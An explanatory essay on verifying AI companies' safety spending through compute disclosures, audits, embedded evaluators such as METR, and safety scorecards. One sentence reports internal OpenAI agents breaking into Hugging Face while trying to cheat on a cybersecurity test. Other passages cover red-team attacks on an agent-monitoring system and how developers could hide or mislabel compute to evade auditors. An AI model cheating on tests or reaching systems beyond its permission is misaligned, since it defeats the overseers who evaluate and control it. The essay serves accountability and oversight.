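Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an employee considering telling a journalist that a published safety share is wrong faces a risk either way. The compute records that would prove it are almost certainly sensitive information, so a company could dismiss the employee under an ordinary policy. Three weeks before the news of his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

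Employees' accounts can also be unreliable. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she learned at the end of 2024 that it was going to disband the Superalignment team. But Kahn had reported the team's end in May 2024. One of them may have confused two reorganisations, or the newspaper may have compressed her testimony. The discrepancy is small, but if accounts of when a team closed can differ by half a year, recollections of its share of the chips should be treated with some caution. Such accounts are also slow to emerge; the estimate of 1 to 2 percent appeared nearly three years after the pledge.

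Penalties for false statements could make up for some of this. A listed company that misleads investors about something important can already face lawsuits and fines. But the penalty has to be large if the company is unlikely to be caught. If a false safety share brings a company $50 million in extra profit and has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable on average.

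Penalties also work only against claims that are specific enough to be false. A prosecutor trying to prove that OpenAI had broken its pledge would first have to establish which chips the pledge covered, over what period and for whose work. Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks would be even harder to disprove. If companies face fines for wrong numbers but not for vague phrases or silence, their lawyers will advise them to stop publishing numbers.

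## Having the figures checked by an auditor

A listed company prepares its own accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them against invoices and bank records so that investors do not have to rely on the company's word. An auditor of an AI developer would do the same for claims about safety, reading records that the public cannot see and reporting whether the company's statements match them.

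Without such access, outsiders can check little. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and tried to verify each using only the information released with it. Only 21 percent, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that others could verify. It recommended audits by third parties, and also that at least one developer measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, to learn whether others could do the same. Under a later proposal, every leading developer would publish audited figures for its computing each day, split between training models and running them. The reasoning was that compute is easier to define than risk, and that rivals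 watching one another's figures would raise the alarm if one of them suddenly sped up. That split alone would not show how much of the compute went to safety.

### How a verified compute disclosure would work

The verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is a newer and much more detailed version of this idea. Lifland argued for it on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later.

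The company first logs every job that runs on its chips in a single database, along with details such as the job's owner and chip type. For a customer's request, the log records the account that sent it, the model that answered and whether the company later trains on the exchange. The log also links related jobs. If an engineer asks an AI model to improve a training method and the model launches 40 experiments, a reviewer can trace all 40 back to that request. Without those links, the request would look like a short conversation and the experiments would have no obvious purpose.

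Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its models on hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The ratios a company chooses for converting between such different chips can change the safety share, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish those ratios.

Reviewers then sort the jobs by purpose, using Dean and Larsen's strict rule for mixed work, and the company estimates how much of its compute is idle. The result might look like this illustration from Dean and Larsen:

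| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Misuse filters | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent has its own row because training on customers' exchanges helps improve the next model. Dean and Larsen add it to the 64 percent, for a capability total of 66 percent.

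The company would publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with each one covering the time since the last so that the company couldn't choose a flattering week. It would also explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Lifland would accept confidential reports, but these would be useless to customers and job applicants.

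Each disclosure would also describe, say, 30 projects drawn at random from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. This would make large-scale mislabelling risky. If a tenth of the category's compute really went to capability research, the chance of drawing at least one capability project would be about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise a capability project from the company's own description, so someone needs to compare the descriptions with the code.

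Besides having an auditor check the figures, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the breakdown somewhere that false statements carry penalties, such as their financial reports. They expect companies would then do a lot of checking themselves before the auditor arrives, because their chief executives and boards could be punished for a false figure.

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own method, but readers can compare two companies only if both use the same one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven principles for standards that companies in different countries could apply in the same way. The principles are also meant to keep standards from discouraging companies from reducing risk. A badly drafted standard could easily discourage them, for example if running more safety tests pushed a developer over a legal threshold.

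### What the auditor has to establish

According to Lifland, the auditor has to verify that the compute it can see goes to the uses the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

An auditor could check the compute it can see by picking jobs from the log, reading their code and asking the people who ran them what they were for. The main danger here is that the company has filed capability research under another heading. Hidden compute is harder to check because the company has not handed over the evidence. The auditor could add up the chips the company has bought or rented, compare the total with the log, and check both against electricity bills. Dean and Larsen worry in particular about computing done outside the company on its behalf, which might not appear in any of these records.

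Lifland thinks almost every plan for slowing or constraining AI development depends on settling both points. Suppose regulators forbid a developer to use a new model for research until it has installed certain safeguards. The developer could obey the rule on every chip the auditor can see and break it on chips the auditor does not know about.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that broad totals are enough. Its author expects that checking the split between training and running models, for instance, would reveal little about whether a developer was keeping to an agreement. The author would instead require evidence from individual jobs, stored so that nobody could later substitute a false version. VCAD partly meets this requirement, since the auditor can inspect single jobs even though the public sees only totals. But the company writes the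 log itself. The post also assumes that two hostile governments are trying to deceive each other, which is a harsher setting than VCAD needs to handle at first.

Employees could help an auditor find what is missing from the logs. AI Futures Project suggested in August that staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government was willing to impose harsh penalties. A large hidden cluster of chips needs engineers to run it, and any of them could tell the auditor.

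### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could withstand companies determined to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade them, but nobody has yet built such a system. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

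An error of that size hardly matters for their own purpose. In their illustration, a developer that agrees to slow down cuts the capability total from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent. If the true figure after the cut were 26 percent, the cut would still be very large.

This imprecision matters much more for a safety share. If as much as 6 percent of all compute could be in the wrong category, a developer that reports using 4 percent for safety research might be doing none. The same doubt would apply to Anthropic's published figure of 6 percent of research compute, which is roughly 4 percent of all its compute. An auditor also could not distinguish a developer at 4 percent from one at 8 percent.

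Mislabelled compute can distort the safety share much more than hidden compute. Suppose a developer logs 100 units of compute, 4 of them for safety, and hides another 6 from the auditor. Its true safety share is 4 out of 106, or 3.8 percent instead of 4. Hidden compute could ruin an agreement to slow down, but it barely affects the safety share. If the developer instead hid nothing but labelled 2 units of capability research as safety, its true share would be 2 percent, half of what it reported.

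Because the safety category is small, an auditor could limit mislabelling by inspecting the code of 30 projects from it, drawn at random in the same way as for the disclosure. If all 30 were safety work, the auditor could be fairly confident that at least 3.6 of the reported 4 percent was too. So a safety share may be easier to verify than a slowdown, if the company and the auditor first agree on how to classify mixed work.

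### Auditing the whole company

A verified safety share would still show only what a developer spends. Brundage and colleagues propose a much broader audit, in which the auditor sees many records besides the division of compute. They want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

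Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues divide them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Draws mainly conclusions about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
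| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more access at higher assurance levels and for audits with a broader scope. This can include access to a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how managers made decisions, and interviews with staff. If a company claims that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the test report and try some of the questions. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the testers, read the raw results and check whether anyone had overruled the testers.

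On this scale, VCAD is more ambitious than its narrow subject suggests. To rule out hidden compute at a company determined to deceive its auditor, the auditor would need something like AAL-4 confidence on that one point. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 still requires years of research, or at least a serious research programme. An audit that assumes the company is reasonably honest and looks for mistakes is much closer to what auditors can do today.

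The authors want auditors to examine companies as well as models because a model can pass every test while the company around it is unsafe. For example, staff may leave the model open to theft, or managers may ignore the test results. An unreleased model can also cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to look at them.

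An audit also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. This would also suit VCAD, since no auditor could investigate a whole company from scratch every two weeks. The auditor could test the logging system thoroughly once or twice a year and rely on samples in between.

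Several of the paper's authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. Such organisations would gain influence if developers adopted the plan. These authors also know from experience how little access outsiders usually get.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei offered outsiders much more access, promising in an essay calling for slower AI progress to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.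 Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work alongside the staff of large banks. This somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says the evaluators are meant to check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that the access would be permanent. Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on other companies doing the same, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said OpenAI would follow, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

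By mid-October Anthropic had made its first full arrangement of this kind, with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

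METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can keep a harsh review from the public, so Amodei's promise of no editorial control does not cover every evaluator. However, SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

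METR had much less power when it began. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, which some people called auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejected that description because METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and was not formally expected to influence the release of the models. By October 2025, Anthropic was giving METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of a risk report. For a later report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over the rest.

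METR is free to criticise a company that gives it access, and has done so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is better evidence of good faith than a favourable review would have been.

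OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But it has given outsiders access for shorter projects. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also with some success.

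None of the reviews on METR's list checks how Anthropic divides its compute. The six people inside the company may be well placed to do this, since they can question the staff who run the jobs. Anthropic could help by giving them the records behind its 6 percent figure and asking them to repeat the calculation.

### Who pays

Most companies pay their own financial auditors, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. The auditor has more to lose if it also sells the client other services. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

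Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator raises a similar concern. Before its agreement with METR, it named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do the job honestly, but customers will have trouble knowing how much weight to give a favourable report.

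Anthropic and Accenture also said that each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. If the 6 percent from Anthropic's sample week is at all typical, the company already spends several times that on computing power for safety research alone, so it could reach that amount without spending more.

METR refuses money from AI companies and from donors who work at frontier developers. Most of its funding comes from donations, with a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it studies and depends on them for access, which a company could withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as Reuters notes, so an organisation that wants to be chosen in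 future has some reason to soften its criticism.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one, and to wait before moving in either direction between auditing a company and working for it. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to hire and assign auditors. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that the United States set up after Enron to oversee accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from favouring their clients.

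### Who may publish, and what stays secret

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose any limits on access and any redactions.

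The fear of leaks is reasonable, but facts that matter to a rival can also matter to someone judging a risk. For example, METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Whether the speed-up will continue depends on what might slow it down, and thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had the analysis of this redacted. METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk.

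A compute audit should suffer less from this, because its main product is a handful of percentages, which reveal little about how any experiment works. The auditor's access is the bigger problem. To classify a research job, an auditor may need to read its code, and the code may reveal the model's architecture, which Anthropic does not share even with METR. The auditor could count any job that it cannot inspect as capability research. The company could then keep its most valuable secrets, most of which presumably concern capabilities, and would have to give the auditor access only to the work that it wanted to count as safety.

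Developers also have to trust that the auditor's computers are secure. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. An auditor with inside access to several frontier developers would be a far more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. AI systems could also summarise or analyse some of it, so that no outsider would have to see the original.

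Even an evaluator who works in a developer's offices learns much of what it knows from employees, and they have to feel safe talking. After OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputes his account. A developer that wants the public to trust its evaluators' findings could give staff written permission to discuss anything with the evaluators, as Anthropic has partly done.

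### The shortage of auditors

An auditor of a frontier developer has to understand how to train AI models, how to secure them and how companies make decisions. Few people understand all three, and the developers employ many of them at salaries that a nonprofit would struggle to match. The nonprofit METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website. If it placed six people at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it would need 30 and have nobody left for its own research.

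Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, because evaluators need a viable way to support themselves. METR's $71 million is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, so developers could easily pay for many more auditors. But the auditors would then be paid by the companies they examine, and training more experts would take time.

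Rules that protect independence also reduce the supply of auditors. Someone who has just left a developer's safety team knows where to look, but a waiting period would keep them from auditing for a year or more, and their knowledge might be out of date by then. Large consulting firms could provide staff quickly, but they are the most likely to have other business with developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist groups form consortia, so that one can examine security while another tests models, and that the field set up an accreditation scheme with different grades and specialities. Accountants could start on a compute audit fairly soon, because they already know how to count assets and trace contracts. They could look for missing chips while a few AI researchers classified the computing jobs.

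Demand for auditors is about to rise. On 3 December 2026, US officials met the six companies that had signed the voluntary safety pledge in September. According to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will check the security of AI models, but the quoted commitments do not mention compute or safety spending. The companies now have less than four weeks to find auditors, and the quickest choice for some may be a firm that already works for them.

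## Scorecards compiled by outside groups

Auditors who can read developers' records are still scarce, so anyone comparing developers today mostly relies on scorecards, which grade several companies on a common list of indicators. Their compilers use public documents, test results and whatever the companies agree to tell them. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. The nonprofit SaferAI rates safety frameworks, which are companies' policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored companies on a website called AI Lab Watch. None of these three scorecards shows how much a company spends on safety, although the index and AI Lab Watch give credit for safety research.

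### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute published the fourth edition of the index in July 2026. Its staff picked nine companies, mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. They collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June. They also used answers from the five companies that returned their 35-question survey.

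| Domain | Indicators | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, safety incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds for action, who makes decisions |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
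| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, positions on regulation |

Seven reviewers, six of them academics and one the head of an advocacy group, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B and 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores, so the ten indicators on information sharing count as much in total as the four on existential safety.

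### Results and changes since Winter 2025

No company scored above a C+ in either of the last two editions.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
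| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades can mislead because the institute appears to round down. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. The scores of the top three companies barely changed.

Lower in the ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey, which it had not done in the winter, while xAI answered only in the winter. Some of the movement may therefore reflect what the companies told the institute rather than what they did. The institute also added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents, and two reviewers left while one joined. These changes could easily account for a difference of a few hundredths of a point, but probably not for a fall of half a point, like those of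 xAI and DeepSeek.

Some domain grades changed more than the overall grades. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in risk assessment. Reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. The reviewers also found that almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed.

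The reviewers were most troubled by the retreat from promises to pause, which Axios made the headline of its article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models' capabilities outran its safety procedures. Under its current policy, a delay depends partly on whether it still has a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind first wrote that it would pause work in certain circumstances, then that it might, and its latest framework contains no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest risk level with one to develop the model with mitigations.

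A company that promises to pause is agreeing to give up revenue for safety, so weakening that promise is fairly direct evidence about its priorities. Anthropic weakened its promise, yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The panel evidently gave more weight to the new policy's greater detail and provision for outside reviews than to the lost commitment. A customer who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

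### How safety research became a grade

Two of the 37 indicators, both in the existential safety domain, come close to measuring investment. One counts a company's publications on technical safety research, and the other describes its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Safety publications, January 2023 to May 2026 | Support for outside researchers | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Funded fellowships, mentors, free model use | D+ |
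| Google DeepMind | 40 | Mentors, a research fund | D |
| OpenAI | 28 | Mentors, a $7.5 million grant, free model use | D+ |
| Meta | 9 | Early access for outside evaluators | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | Downloadable models | F |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 each | Downloadable models | F |
| xAI | 0 | None found | F |

The institute took its list of publications up to July 2025 from AI Lab Watch. Its staff added later work and several companies that the website had not covered. The list includes research on interpretability, dangerous capabilities and deliberately flawed models, but leaves out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It does not adjust for a company's size or for how much work went into each publication.

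The evidence on outside support covers money, programmes and permissions, which can't be added together. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an alignment research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up. Google DeepMind's fund supposedly gives away $5 million to $15 million a year, but that figure comes from a third-party directory of grants, not the company. OpenAI and Anthropic offer free model use that is usually worth about $1,000 per researcher, which costs the companies very little.

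The only support the index lists for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral is that anyone can download their models and study them closely. This helps researchers, but a company may release a model to win users without caring about safety. Releasing a model also lets anyone retrain it to remove its safeguards. The index has a separate indicator for protection against such retraining, so the same release could raise a company's score in one domain and lower it in another.

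Reviewers gave one grade for the whole domain, which covers the publications and the outside support as well as a company's strategy for very advanced AI and its monitoring of models used internally. The institute's guidance for this grade is mostly about strategy. An A requires a comprehensive plan with quantitative safeguards, and an F means the company has no credible plan. A company could therefore double its safety research and still get a D if it published no such plan.

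The grades did not closely track the number of publications. OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind with 12 fewer publications, and Meta, with nine, got the same F as xAI, which had none. Google DeepMind's total rose from 30 to 40 between the two editions, although some of the additions may be older papers, and its grade stayed at D. Research still made some difference. The institute reports that the top three companies scored above the rest only because of their research records and support for outsiders.

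If a reviewer weighted the four indicators in this domain equally, publications and outside support would make up half of the domain's score and about 8 percent of the overall score. The index is therefore a poor guide to how much a company invests in safety research, and the publication counts are more informative than the grade.

### What the index cannot see

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official company reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also acknowledges that a company with poor practices is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little. Z.ai, for example, said in the survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published one. It got an F for existential safety, which may be fair or far too harsh.

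Some kinds of spending are missing. The institute wanted to assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, but companies rarely disclose this. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security without disclosing it would get no credit.

The index is most useful for checking whether a company has publicly done something that others have. If Anthropic and OpenAI can publish a whistleblower policy, readers can reasonably ask why Mistral has not. The index is much less useful for comparing how hard companies work on safety out of public view.

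### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

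Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

The room for improvement varies by area. On governance, the imaginary company would score 75 percent against a median of 20. Most companies could catch up by, for instance, naming an executive responsible for risk or giving internal auditors a role. On risk analysis, the imaginary company would score only 28 percent against a median of 17, because even the best frameworks are vague about how much risk is acceptable.

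SaferAI has changed its rating scale. It used to grade companies out of 5, and none came close to the 4 needed for "strong" risk management, according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. SaferAI still updates its ratings, and the Future of Life Institute lists July 2026 as the latest update.

A good framework score gives little information about resources. Meta promises in its framework to give its director of alignment and risk enough people, money and computing power to do the job well. Anthropic makes one of its executives responsible for allocating sufficient resources to its policy, but neither company names an amount. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that companies may not keep their commitments.

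### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch covered more than frameworks. Stein-Perlman listed actions companies could take to avert catastrophe, collected public information about what they were doing, and gave seven companies percentage scores. The categories included sharing information about risks, planning for dangerous capabilities and doing safety research that others could use.

The scores were mostly very low. For planning, Google DeepMind received 26 percent, Anthropic 14 and Microsoft 1, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored zero. No company scored above 5 percent for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

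Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect the past year's safety frameworks, incidents or staff transfers. It is still a useful record of what companies had disclosed by then, and the AI Safety Index still includes its list of research.

Stein-Perlman was uneasy about the numbers from the start. The announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, describes the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100 percent, or 37 percent, meant and called it silly to score companies by guesswork. Another replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Google DeepMind's 26 percent for its plans, against Anthropic's 14, shows a ranking that a reader might miss in pages of notes, but it does not mean that Google DeepMind's plans are almost twice as good.

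### Whether the scorecards agree

The index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, but they grade it differently. In late 2025 the index's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+, while SaferAI scored it at 34 percent, a failing grade in most schools. SaferAI was comparing the framework with mature practice in other dangerous industries, whereas the index's reviewers may have expected less of a young industry.

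AI Lab Watch and the index disagree more about planning. Google DeepMind had the highest planning score on AI Lab Watch, and OpenAI had zero. In the Winter 2025 index, Future of Life Institute reviewers gave both companies a D for existential safety, and in the summer they put OpenAI slightly ahead. The reviewers also considered research and internal monitoring, which may have made up for OpenAI's lack of a plan.

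The scorecards are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The index uses SaferAI's list of indicators for safety frameworks, and SaferAI also gave the institute its underlying evidence. The publication counts come largely from AI Lab Watch. All three rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so if Anthropic described its practices too favourably, it could do well on every scorecard as a result. The index's reviewers do their own grading but add very little new evidence.

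### Why raters disagree

Investors have the same trouble with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records. According to the business school MIT Sloan, scores from five prominent agencies had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted the indicators of six rating agencies into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. They distinguish three sources:

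- **Scope:** one agency rates something that another ignores, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement:** two agencies judge the same thing by different evidence, for example by counting a factory's safety rules or its accidents.
- **Weight:** two agencies attach different importance to the same thing.

Berg and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope and only 6 percent to weight.

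The same method works for AI scorecards. Suppose scorecard A gives a developer 80 out of 100 for its safety framework and 60 for its research, and weights them equally. Scorecard B gives the same developer 50 for its framework, 60 for its research and 25 for its record of incidents, with weights of 40, 20 and 40 percent. B's framework score is lower because B deducts points for phrases such as "may consider".

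| Step from A to B | Calculation | Score | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard A | (80 + 60) ÷ 2 | 70 | |
| Use B's score for the framework | (50 + 60) ÷ 2 | 55 | Measurement, −15 |
| Add incidents | (50 + 60 + 25) ÷ 3 | 45 | Scope, −10 |
| Use B's weights | 20 + 12 + 10 | 42 | Weight, −3 |

Measurement explains a little over half of the 28-point gap, scope about a third, and weight the rest. The split depends on the order of the steps. If incidents were added before the new framework score, scope would account for 15 points and measurement for 10.

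Scope clearly matters in the real scorecards, because SaferAI rates only one of the index's six domains. Within that domain, the difference between a C+ and 34 percent probably comes mostly from measurement. Nobody can do the full calculation for the index, because its reviewers grade whole domains, not separate indicators.

Weights seem to matter little to the index too. Each domain now counts for a sixth of the total. If domains were instead weighted by their number of indicators, the published letter grades would produce the same ranking, except that Alibaba Cloud would overtake Z.ai, which is only 0.01 ahead. Letting readers choose their own weights would therefore resolve few disagreements. They would gain more from seeing the evidence and reasoning behind each score, as SaferAI already lets them do.

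Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores in particular categories. The index could have the same problem. Anthropic had the best grade in every domain in Winter 2025 and led five of the six in the summer. It may be the most careful company in every area, but reviewers who think so may also grade it generously when the evidence is unclear.

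### Criticisms and replies

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Alongside its press release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, it lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that it launched in February 2026. One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a statement that the institute itself issued in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company can take safety seriously and still think a ban is a bad idea.

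The institute can reply that outside reviewers set the grades, that it chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, and that it publishes the evidence they saw. The statement is also just one of ten indicators in its domain, and would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score if reviewers treated all ten equally. This largely answers the worry about that indicator, but the institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. It would be better to drop the statement, since the index would lose almost nothing and avoid an easy objection.

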